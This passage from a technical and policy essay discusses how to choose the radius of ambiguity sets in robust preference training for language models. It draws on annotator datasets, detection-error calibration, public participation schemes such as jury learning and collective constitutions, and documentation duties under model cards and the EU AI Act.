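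Their second experiment comes closer to modelling variation between people. Three simulated groups, which preferred thorough, concise or balanced text, ranked eight continuations of each of 8,000 film review prompts. The training data weighted the groups equally, and the evaluation changed the weights. At an evaluation radius of 0.05, one group could grow from a third of the population to 49%, and at 0.5 it could reach 82%. Averaged over the prompts, the robust policy beat the baseline under at least 76.6% of the sampled populations for every combination of training and evaluation radii. Larger training radii did not help. At the smallest evaluation radius, that share fell from 98.6% to 93.4% as the training radius rose from 0.01 to 0.15.

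The two radii are in different units, so this result does not establish that a small radius is enough. The method's radius limits changes in the pairwise probabilities, while the evaluation radius limits changes in the groups' weights. The experiment also used three scoring rules in place of the groups, and every test population was a mixture of these rules. A developer therefore cannot learn from it how far a fourth kind of reader might be from these three.

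### Measured differences between annotator populations

Asking different populations to judge the same responses would give the most direct evidence of variation between people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains feedback from 1,500 participants and compares them with the annotators in earlier work. The table shows annotators' ages in two early studies, one for Anthropic's HH dataset and one by OpenAI.

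| Age | Anthropic, 28 people | OpenAI, 19 people | PRISM, 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 7.1% | 26.3% | 19.8% |
| 25–34 | 39.3% | 47.4% | 30.3% |
| 35–44 | 42.9% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| 45–54 | 10.7% | 10.5% | 13.9% |
| 55–64 | 0% | 5.3% | 13.1% |

The 28 people in the first column contributed more than 80% of the feedback in their study. Matching their age distribution to PRISM's would mean replacing 36% of them, a total variation distance of 0.36. For the OpenAI group, the distance is 0.24. A developer could use these distances as radii for group shares, as TPO defines them. Both are larger than the 0.2 at which Jian and Yang stopped. Under chi-squared or KL, no radius would be large enough for the first group, because it contains nobody aged 55 to 64.

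Differences in age do not show how far preferences differ. PRISM's participants are also not a sample of all users, and *PLURAL* (2026), a more recent multi-country dataset, describes them as heavily Western. A developer who set her radius by the distance to PRISM would therefore prepare for PRISM's population.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured preferences more directly. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, with four responses to each. The team wrote or edited three of the responses to express two opposite values and a balance between them. After a loss, for example, one response offered religious comfort, another secular comfort, and the third a mixture. The fourth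 response was a language model's default answer.

People varied widely within every country. The team also collected free responses to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, nearly all of these leaned towards secular and individualist values, and they matched only 41% of the people's preference scores. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses contained none that expressed traditional values or put security first.

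The estimated radius depends on which responses people are shown, because they can reveal a difference in preference only if the responses offer that choice. Suppose 90% of one population and 10% of another prefer a traditional response when they have the option, and that they otherwise choose alike. Measured from an even split, each population's chi-squared divergence is 0.64 on prompts that offer the choice and zero on the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling produced a traditional response in 15% of sets, which would make the average divergence 0.10. Instructing the model to write four responses with diverse values raised the rate to 60%, which would make the average 0.38. The estimated radius would roughly quadruple even though people's preferences stayed the same.

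For this reason, Zhang and colleagues argue that even PRISM cannot reveal some of the main differences in values. They used the second way of generating responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people labelled each of more than 2,500 prompts and sets of responses, which makes it possible to see how opinion divides on a single question. But ten labels are few for this purpose. With four responses in a set, chance alone would produce an average chi-squared divergence of 0.3 between the observed shares and the true ones. A developer would have to subtract this before treating the remainder as disagreement between populations.

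The choice of prompts also affects the estimated radius. For its comparison with Community Alignment, *PLURAL* used only prompts written by participants, because the instructions had asked participants to raise something important to them. Prompts about family and religion usually divide people more than requests for help with a spreadsheet. A radius estimated from one kind of prompt would be too large or too small for the other, so the developer needs to know what her users will ask.

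After this filtering, Community Alignment had 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil. India supplied 62% of the rows from the two countries, although it has roughly seven times as many people as Brazil. Weighting the countries by population would raise India's share to about 87%, a total variation distance of 0.25 from the row-based distribution. Distance from a reference distribution is meaningful only after someone decides whether that distribution should reflect rows, inhabitants or expected users.

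GlobalOpinionQA, the survey data that Ramesh and colleagues used for five countries, avoids the problem of missing responses because people chose from fixed answers. One can also calculate divergences directly from its percentages. For example, if 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement, the chi-squared divergence of the second country's answers from the first's is 0.17. But survey opinions differ from preferences between chatbot responses, since a person may hold a firm view and still want an even-handed answer.

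When a developer can measure a difference, she may do better to move the centre of the ambiguity set than to enlarge its radius. A chi-squared set wide enough to let a group grow from 5% to 10% also contains populations without that group. If she knows that the group makes up 10% of users, she can weight the data accordingly and use the radius to cover only what she does not know. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* treats the centre and radius as separate quantities to estimate.

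Annotator datasets could give a minimum for the radius but not a maximum. Any population that researchers have already observed is clearly possible, but people they didn't recruit may be further from the training data. None of the robust preference methods described here uses such datasets to set its radius.

### Tests on shifted datasets

One can also train on one dataset, test on another, and see which radius helps. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested it on two other datasets. They applied total variation sets to the reward model, to the reinforcement learning that follows, and to DPO. Robust training improved accuracy on the new datasets on average, and markedly on reasoning tasks.

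The algorithm finds the worst-case weights within each batch. In a batch of 100 comparisons at a radius of 0.1, the ten with the lowest losses would drop out and the one with the highest loss would receive 11% of the weight. The guarantees hold for any radius, and a larger one mainly means that training needs larger batches. Mandal and colleagues object to an earlier robust method because "it is unclear how to choose" its set of possible reward functions. The same objection could apply to their own radius, ρ, which the theory takes as given.

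Their stated goal is to handle a change in prompts. Whether this is the right change to prepare for depends on what usually differs between populations. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) distinguishes changes in the inputs from changes in how labels depend on the inputs. In image recognition, most shifts are in the inputs, because people agree on what a picture shows wherever it was taken. In tables of data about people, how labels depend on the inputs often changes, because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. This line of work includes WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark by Jiashuo Liu and colleagues.

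Preference data resemble tabular data more than images. Each record contains a prompt and two responses, but usually not the religion, occupation or mood of the person who chose between them. When the mix of people changes, the same two responses will get different labels. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* notes that, with this kind of shift, the original data may provide little insight into the new population. A preference radius may therefore be hard to estimate from the training data alone.

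A small number of labels from the new population would help separate the two kinds of shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a loss of performance into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relationship between inputs and labels, and applies this method to predicting employment from census records. As a simplified example for preferences, suppose a reward model's accuracy falls from 70% on its own annotators to 60% on a new population. If the developer reweights the original comparisons to match the new prompts and accuracy is 68%, then two points of the loss come from the change in prompts and eight from the change in preferences. Most of the developer's allowance should then go to labels, which TPO and DPO-PRO can vary separately.

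A test on one new dataset can show that a radius was too small or needlessly large for that shift, but it cannot show how large the next shift will be. With several populations, the developer could measure the distance from her annotators to each and take the largest as her radius. If the next population were interchangeable with those she measured, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool, it would fall within the radius with probability k/(k + 1), where k is the number measured. The five countries in Community Alignment would give 83%, and reaching 95% would take 19 populations.

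The assumption behind this calculation is doubtful, because researchers choose countries where they have partners, translators and recruitment firms. The populations left out are likely to differ from those included in ways that affect what people want, so the true probability could be much lower than 83%. A radius based on this calculation is still more informative than one with no stated basis, because a critic could name a population she believes is further away and ask someone to measure it.

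### Detection-error probabilities

Economists have faced the same problem in models where a government or investor doubts the accuracy of its own forecasts. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who developed much of this theory, proposed preparing for alternatives that would be hard to tell apart from the reference model with the available data. Imagine a statistician who sees a sample and has to say whether it came from the reference model or the worst-case alternative. The detection-error probability is

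½ Pr(chooses the alternative when the reference is true) + ½ Pr(chooses the reference when the alternative is true)

The detection error probability is 0.5 when the two models are indistinguishable and approaches zero as they become easier to tell apart. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), a study of government debt, follows earlier work in accepting alternatives with a probability of at least 0.2. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) uses the same probability to set the size of a neighbourhood around a statistical model, and describes the purpose as calibrating the researcher's "fear of misspecification".

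This gives a radius in terms that people can understand. For a small chi-squared divergence D and n independent observations, the detection-error probability is approximately Φ(−½ √(nD)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting it to 0.2 gives

radius = 2.83 / n

With 10,000 independent comparisons, the radius is 0.00028, and a group with a 5% share could rise to 5.4%. This is even less than under the calibration of Sahu and Wells, though the 0.2 threshold is only a convention. The number of observations matters just as much. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* refers both to a sample of 74 observations and to 240 periods, a number chosen to match earlier studies. At the same threshold, the 5% group could reach 9.3% with 74 observations and 7.4% with 240.

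By this standard, the radius of 0.1 used in several preference methods would be too large for any dataset with more than about 28 independent observations. That conclusion would be sensible if the only worry were that the annotators' preferences had been estimated badly. Hansen and Sargent's approach suits an economy with a single history, where an alternative far from the reference would probably have shown up in the data. Preference data, however, only describe the annotators. Users in a country that supplied no annotators might be very easy to distinguish from them, but that does not make those users any less likely to use the model. No robust preference method described here uses detection errors to set its radius.

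Whether a shift can be detected is also a poor guide to whether it matters. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of a city divided into two police districts. If demand grows evenly across the city, a statistical test will detect the change, but the best boundary stays where it was. If the same amount of demand moves from one neighbourhood to another, the boundary should move too. They therefore test how much worse the current decision is than the best available one. A language model developer could similarly ask how much a new population would gain from a model trained on its own preferences. Someone using their test still has to choose how much loss to tolerate, but that choice is easier to discuss than the choice of a radius.

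The economist Christopher Sims objected to worst-case methods in 2001. A decision that is best in the worst case is usually also best under some ordinary forecast, and he argued that people should write out that forecast and ask whether they believe it. A forecast can be close to the reference model, or hard to distinguish from it, and still not be believable.

This advice is easy to apply to preference training, because the worst-case weights are a forecast of who the users will be. In the 90/10 example, KLDPO at a temperature of 1 trains the model as though the dissenting tenth made up 40% of users. A developer planning to launch in a country where about 40% of people share the dissenting view would have good grounds for that setting. If she could find no such population, she would have to defend the extra weight as caution or as concern for the people the model serves badly.

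## Who should choose the set: developers, deployers, users or public bodies

Evidence about populations can narrow the range of defensible ambiguity sets, but someone still has to choose within that range. In the experiments described so far, the researchers made that choice. A developer could instead leave it to the organizations that deploy the model, the people who use it, or a public body. The closest precedents are for related choices, such as whose labels a classifier follows or which principles a language model learns.

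### Allocating seats on a jury

When annotators disagree about whether an online comment is toxic, a standard classifier learns to follow the majority. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) instead requires the person building the classifier to state whose judgments it should follow. That person describes who should fill each seat on a twelve-member jury, for example a Black woman or a conservative man.

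The team used a dataset in which 17,280 annotators had rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. For each new comment, the program draws 100 twelve-person juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of those averages. The model's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

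A jury specifies a single population, so choosing one moves the centre of an ambiguity set but doesn't give it a radius. But the program can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its decision, and the size of that change works like a radius. Suppose eight jurors come from a group with a predicted rating of 0.6 and four from a group with a predicted rating of 1.5, and a comment counts as toxic if the average is above 1. The average is 0.9. Replacing one juror from the first group with one from the second raises it to 0.975, and replacing two raises it to 1.05, so the decision changes at a total variation distance of 2/12, or 0.17. Most people would find "two seats in twelve" easier to judge than "a radius of 0.17".

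Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform, but could analyse only 16 of the juries. The standard classifier's training data amounted to a jury that was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, making them roughly three-quarters non-White, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Thirteen moderators said they aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave more seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators had disagreed about.

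The study shows that people, when asked, choose very different weights from those in the data. It is weaker evidence that these moderators were the right people to ask. All 18 were under 35, and the form let them specify race, gender and political affiliation but not age or religion, although the dataset recorded both. No real community had to live with the results. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could use the method to exclude a group deliberately, and they leave open who should control it. They suggest publishing each jury's composition and letting people contest it, as lawyers in American courts can contest the removal of a juror on impermissible grounds.

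### Principles from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write the principles for a language model. Anthropic collaborated on the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI. The project used constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges and revises responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution.

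A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, and had to vote on 30 before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant, hateful or unusable, 275 remained.

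A clustering algorithm divided the participants into two opinion groups, one almost twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. One with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller scores 0.67, even though slightly more people support it overall. The smaller group can therefore block a statement, just as a small group can dominate the worst case in a group-robust method. The researchers accepted the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, explaining that there was no "true" reference point.

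Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models were about equally good at language and mathematics. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. The public's model was also two to three percentage points less representative of American political opinions across the whole political spectrum, probably because it declined to answer more often. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

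*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this objection because it protects both opinion groups. But a statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81 and passes, even if the same kind of people make up the dissenting tenth in both. The procedure also avoids the kind of decision that an ambiguity set requires, because it selects statements on which the groups agree, whereas the size of the set matters most when people disagree. Huang and colleagues say they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

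For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, rank four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. It compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied its Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political, sexual and graphic content and on criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and automated systems turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that the participants shared and did not check the final proposals with them.

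*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that companies do not seem to have meaningfully adopted such efforts. OpenAI's amendments are a modest exception, but the company still decided which to accept. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder, from staged events through consultation to real control. Both projects were consultations on this ladder, because participants' votes and rankings did not bind the company.

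### Choosing among finished responses

The organization that deploys a model could also make the choice, without training anything. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, start from a set of responses that a model has already written and use ratings from several people to select one. If R is the rating a randomly chosen person would give a response, the method selects the response with the highest value of

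V = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)]

This is the Kolm-Pollak formula again, applied to ratings, with β as the aversion to inequality (not the DPO penalty of the same name). Suppose eight people in ten rate one response 9 and the other two rate it 3, while everyone rates a second response 7. The first has the higher mean, 7.8, and ranks higher as long as β is below about 0.22. Above that, the second ranks higher. A deployer could therefore use β to decide how much a divisive answer has to please its supporters before users see it. Zou and colleagues also offer "deployment knobs" that limit or penalize how far V falls below the mean. A separate rule selects the least divisive response among those with nearly the highest V.

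In a test with human raters on a set of conversation prompts, the version with this rule had a mean rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for selection by the highest mean. The typical spread between raters fell from 0.67 to 0.55. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the mean rose from 7.62 to 8.34. Surprisingly, caution raised the average. One likely reason is that a divisive response can get a high mean from a few ratings by luck, which would not be expected to repeat with the different raters used for evaluation. These results support using the method, but they are not evidence about how to divide benefits between groups whose preferences are known.

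When human ratings are unavailable, the method estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's score changes after small changes in wording. The estimate's rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, but it fell to 0.41 after Zou and colleagues controlled for mean score and response length. They recommend using the estimate to screen prompts, not to measure how divided people are.

A deployer may know her users much better than the developer does, which puts her in a good position to use such a control. A hospital can ask its patients, and a school can ask its pupils' parents. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a form of pluralism in which users or deployers choose between value perspectives within safe limits, and CIP hopes that communities will train models suited to their own cultures. But a deployer can select only from the responses the model writes. Zhang and colleagues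 found that most sets of four sampled responses contained none that expressed traditional values. For those sets, no setting of β would help users who wanted such a response.

Leaving the choice to deployers also splits up the evidence about small groups. Suppose 50 deployers each collect 500 ratings, 4% of them from one group. Together they have 1,000 ratings from that group, but each has only 20, too few to estimate reliably how well the model serves it. The same person could also receive good protection from one service and none from another. Sharing data would solve the shortage of ratings, but preventing such gaps in protection would require a minimum level that no deployer could reduce.

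### Knowledge, interests and authority

Developers have the best information about what a setting does. They can see the losses, train alternatives and notice when an algorithm does not match its formula. Errors in published radii and constants show that even specialists easily get this wrong. The developer also remains responsible for the finished model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), is a public example of a developer's choice. It describes the values the company intends its model to have, and its staff wrote it with feedback from outside reviewers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly presents the Spec as a public reference that people can criticize and help improve.

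Publishing a choice makes it easier to criticize, but the developer still has an interest in the outcome. A group with 1% of users may bring in much less than 1% of revenue, and protecting it may slightly worsen the product for everyone else. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) makes a related point about the risk thresholds that are supposed to govern how fast companies build stronger models. A company cannot reassure a rival if it defines the thresholds and engages the evaluators itself. A small group of users has similar reason to doubt a minimum group size that the developer both chose and tested.

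The people a model affects have the strongest claim to a say, because they are the ones harmed when the radius is wrong. They also know things that can't be inferred from losses, such as whether a bad answer is a nuisance or a humiliation. But those who take part are usually the ones with time, confidence and a good internet connection. *The urban right to AI* (2026) cites research that participation does not make a decision legitimate unless organizers also share power and provide resources. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) adds that a fair process can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. This matters particularly for an ambiguity set, because a vote among users could let the majority decide how much protection everyone else gets.

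A public body could claim authority over people who never volunteered. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes whether a system pursues its objectives well from who had the right to set them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* applies this distinction to the US military's use of Anthropic's Claude, including to identify targets in Iran in March 2026. It credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company, but argues that such questions should be settled by legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, not by one chief executive.

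The same episode is also a reason for caution about public authority, because the government had banned Claude across its agencies. A government that controlled the ambiguity set could disadvantage a disfavoured minority without naming it, for example by setting the minimum protected size at 5% of the population when the minority makes up 3%. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments, which would reduce this danger. The assembly would still need a way to make companies comply.

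Public decisions can be slow, but they can still be made in the time it takes to develop a model. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they spent more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Choosing a minimum group size is a narrower task, and the answer could apply to several generations of models.

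Developers and citizens could also share the decision. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent committee that divides its seats between developers and randomly drawn citizens. Anyone could propose a principle or challenge an existing one. If a disagreement persisted and divided people by social position, the constitution would record the minority's wording beside the majority's.

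They simulated such a committee with 50 seats and 1,000 citizens, some of whom tried to insert harmful principles. When developers held half the seats, the process remained reliable until more than 55% of citizens were hostile. The next table covers cases in which at least 75% of citizens were hostile and used a mixture of harmful proposals and false challenges.

| Seats held by developers | Typical share of adopted principles that were harmless |
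|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |

Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving 75% of the seats for developers would reduce citizens' power. The results in the table also depend on their assumption that no developer is hostile. If some developers were hostile, the citizens' seats would be the safeguard under the same voting rule. Even with no hostile participants, an average of 465 items were waiting for a decision at the end of the simulation, so a real committee would need enough time and staff to keep up.

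### Who picks the participants

Every attempt to consult people involves a regress, because whoever invites the participants has already chosen a population, which is what the participants were supposed to help decide. Huang and colleagues chose American adults who knew about generative AI, and OpenAI chose people who could read English. Beltoft and colleagues connect this difficulty to the political theorist Jon Elster's work on constitution-making, where the authority that would justify a founding process cannot exist before the founding.

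Random selection prevents organizers from picking people who agree with them, but someone still has to supply the list to draw from. For a county, the fairly obvious choice is a list of residents. For a language model, the list could include current users, adults in the countries where the model is available, or everyone whom its answers affect. The mothers in the ARMMAN programme would appear only on the last list, since health workers would use the model to decide whom to call.

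A random panel can also leave out small groups by chance. A panel of 40 has a 67% probability of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and a 13% probability of including nobody from a group that makes up 5%. A minimum group size matters most to people in these small groups. Organizers could reserve seats for them, but only by listing the groups in advance, which again raises the question of who writes the list.

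An appeals process lets people object without being invited to. Someone who believes the model serves her community badly could ask for a test, and the developer would have to change the set or explain why it won't. This works best for groups that are organized and know they are losing out. People who share only an unusual way of phrasing questions may never discover that they form a group. DRO methods that reweight examples by their loss could help by identifying clusters of high-loss examples for someone to investigate.

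Periodic revision limits how long a bad first choice lasts. Beltoft and colleagues include it in their process, and *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that public decisions can rest on a provisional consensus, with contestable procedures, public reasons, recorded dissent and ways to revise the result. But revision can repeat the original mistake if each new panel consists of current users. In the feedback loop that Hashimoto's team described, badly served people leave the product, so they would also lose their votes. Drawing the panel from residents or former users would avoid this.

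None of these replies provides a neutral starting point, but the regress does not make all starting points equally good. Organizers could test how much the choice of list matters by putting the same question to separate panels of users, residents and people whom the model's decisions affect. If all three panels set the minimum group size near 5%, it makes little difference who chose the list. If one panel says 2% and another says 15%, the choice matters, and the organizers would have to explain whose answer they followed.

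### A question that a panel could answer

Most people couldn't say whether a chi-squared radius should be 0.1 or 0.4, but they can judge the consequences. Suppose 90 of every 100 users want answer A to a question, the other 10 want answer B, and the model has no information about which group a user belongs to. With a logarithmic loss like DPO's, training makes the probability of B equal to the share of the training weight given to the users who want B, up to 50%.

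| How training counts the dissenters | Majority users who get their answer | Dissenters who get theirs | Total out of 100 | Chi-squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As 10% of users (ordinary training) | 81 | 1 | 82 | 0 |
| As 20% | 72 | 2 | 74 | 0.11 |
| As 30% | 63 | 3 | 66 | 0.44 |
| As 50% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 1.78 |

A panel could discuss this table without the last column. Moving from the first row to the second gives one more dissenter the answer they want, while nine people in the majority lose theirs. This is Okun's leaky bucket with people in place of dollars. Some would refuse that exchange if the question were about recipes but accept it if the majority's answer would insult the dissenters. The panel might also point out that the model could ask users what they want, which would be better than any option in the table.

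In plain terms, a panel has to decide how small a group can be before training stops protecting it, and how much worse the average result may become in exchange. It has to answer both questions together. Even a modest-sounding rule such as "Protect every group with at least 10% of users" takes a radius of 9 to guarantee in the strong sense of Hashimoto and colleagues. In this example, that radius gives the same result as the last row, with 32 fewer people in every 100 getting the answer they want.

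A developer can also phrase the choice between divergences as a plain question. She could describe two models with the same average performance, one that fails a tenth of users moderately and another that fails a hundredth of them severely, and ask which is worse. For a Wasserstein method, she could ask which of two communities missing from the data has needs closer to those of the people in it.

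Other parts remain technical. Specialists have to convert the answers into a radius or temperature under the right convention, estimate how many labels are errors, and check that the trained model matches the table's figures. The panel could not do this work and does not need to, but it does need protection from whoever prepares the options, because a developer who shows only three rows has already excluded the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected in advance shaped the feedback it received. A panel could ask for more rows, and outside evaluators could train a few of the models themselves to confirm the figures.

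Real models will not match a simple table exactly, so the panel's answer works better as two limits than as a radius. For example, the panel might say that groups of 10% should count for at least twice their share, provided that no more than 8 people in 100 lose the answer they want. The developer would then look for a setting that satisfies both limits. If no setting does, she should return to the panel with the new figures instead of deciding for herself which limit to relax.

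## What developers would have to report for the choice to be disputed

If a panel decides that groups with 10% of users should count double, it cannot tell whether the trained model reflects that decision unless the developer reports what happened in training. Deployers, regulators and users outside the panel depend on the same information. To dispute an ambiguity set, they need to know its reference distribution, what may vary, the distance measure, the radius and the reason for choosing it. They also need results at other settings, because someone who objects to one radius has to show that another would have been better.

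### What six methods disclose

Research papers are written to explain a method to strangers, so developers should reveal more in them than they do elsewhere. The table covers the five papers behind six of the methods described earlier.

| Method | Centre of the set | What may vary | Distance | What fixes the size | Reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | Training comparisons | Weight of each comparison | KL | Temperature, 0.005 to 0.1 | None in the main text |
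| Wasserstein DPO | Training comparisons | In theory everything, in practice the wording | Wasserstein, with the transport cost left open in the theory | Penalty strength, 0.005 or 0.01 | None in the main text |
| Dr. DPO | Training comparisons | Weight of each comparison | KL | Temperature β′ | Lower values discount doubtful pairs |
| DPO-PRO | Estimated preference on each pair | That preference only | Chi-squared | Radius of 0.008, 0.03 or 0.1 | None in the main text |
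| TPO | Group shares, prompts and labels in the data | All three, separately | Wasserstein, with transport costs stated | Three radii, chosen from lists | Average validation accuracy |
| Regret method | Learned reward model | Users' scores for responses | Wasserstein, ℓ1 cost | A budget that can grow during training | Gap between two reward models in a pilot |

A reader could reconstruct most of these sets in outline, but would often struggle to tell how large they are or why they are that size. Xu and colleagues report temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1 for their 1-billion-parameter model, and 0.005 and 0.01 for their 8-billion-parameter one. The ranges do not overlap, so nobody can separate the effect of temperature from that of model size. Wu and colleagues describe a β′ of 0.5 as conservative, because it reduces the influence of doubtful pairs, and a β′ of 2 as tolerating more risk. Someone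 who thought the doubtful pairs were sincere minority opinions might call 0.5 the riskier setting.

Kim and colleagues give the clearest set of results at different radii. When a reward model was the judge, the smallest radius, 0.008, had the highest win rate on UltraFeedback without added noise, and the largest, 0.1, had the highest with 60% noise. A developer who knew how noisy her labels were could use these figures to choose a radius. But the best radius also depends on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same high-noise models, 0.03 came first, at 29.0%, and 0.1 came last of the three, at 28.0%.

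They also say openly that they chose chi-squared as the distance because it gives a simple formula, and that KL would need only a quick one-dimensional search. Saving so little computation is a weak reason for a choice that changes how much dissent the method allows. If 90% of people prefer one response and the radius is 0.1, chi-squared lets dissent rise from 10% to 19.5%, while KL lets it rise to about 26%.

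Jian and Yang describe what may vary more fully than the other papers do, and they list every radius they tried, which gives 80 possible combinations of the three radii. But they do not report which combination the search selected for their main benchmark, and their code is not public. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the smallest cluster, with 3% of the data, could grow to 4% or to 23% in the version that produced the results. In a separate test, they varied one radius at a time and found that the group radius had only a mild effect on accuracy, whereas a large label radius could reduce it. If accuracy barely changes with the group radius, it gives developers little reason to prefer one value, and they need another reason for their choice.

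Wang and colleagues offer the best reason for a starting value in the regret method. They score a pilot sample with both the training reward model and a stronger one, and use the difference between the scores as a first guess. They also used the stronger model to tune the other settings and apparently to evaluate the final results, so that evaluation was not fully independent.

The published default budget is 2.5 times the number of responses sampled per prompt. Under the paper's scaling, that admits users whose scores differ from the reward model's by an average of 2.5 points per response, about as much as the training reward had risen by the method's best point. The best-performing version also adds ten times the model's drift from its starting point to the budget. That drift was 32.5 at the best point, so if the budget uses the same measure, it had grown by about 325. A critic who knew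 only the starting value would know very little about the set in force by then.

### Documentation and legal duties

The NeurIPS machine-learning conference has authors complete a checklist, which Jian and Yang reprint. One question is whether the paper specifies its hyperparameters and "how they were chosen". Jian and Yang answer yes and point to their search over validation accuracy. This is a normal answer, and it shows that authors can satisfy the question by saying little, even when a hyperparameter decides who receives protection. The checklist also covers unfair effects on specific groups, but under a different heading, so authors need not connect those effects to how they chose their hyperparameters.

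Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, documents that accompany models, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card describes a model's training algorithm, parameters and any "fairness constraints or other applied approaches", and reports performance separately for relevant groups. If a classifier has a decision threshold, the card should also explain why the developer chose it. The radius of an ambiguity set deserves the same explanation, although the template does not mention radii.

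Datasheets, from Gebru and colleagues' *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), describe the data instead of the model. The dataset's creators state whether it identifies subpopulations, how large each is, and who helped collect the data. A good datasheet would show most of the group shares in the reference distribution and help readers notice who is missing, but it would not show how training later changed the weights.

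Reward Reports come closest to what a critic needs. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes them as living documents that track the "design choices and assumptions behind what a particular automated system is optimizing for". A report covers the intended objective, the people affected, their means of recourse, and a log of changes. An ambiguity set would fit under the objective, and the log would show when someone enlarged or shrank it, though developers are not required to write these reports.

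Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what the model "is designed to optimise for". This seems to cover a robust objective, because the radius of the ambiguity set is an assumption about how far users may differ from annotators. But the Act does not mention ambiguity sets, so a provider could treat the radius as a minor parameter and leave it out.

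Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to give the Annex XI documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The public has no right to see it and gets only a summary of the content used for training. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information under Annex XII, which doesn't include the rationale for design choices. A hospital that knows its patients well could therefore deploy a model without learning which patients the training had prepared it for. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the Annex XI requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

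The Model Documentation Form in the EU's 2025 Code of Practice turns Annex XI into a list of fields. One field covers "how and why key design choices were made" and has a recommended length of 200 words, which is enough to state a radius and defend it. But the form's example of a training description mentions only that the model learned from a dataset of human preferences to align it with human values. A provider could follow that example closely without identifying whose preferences they were. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of this information but does not require it.

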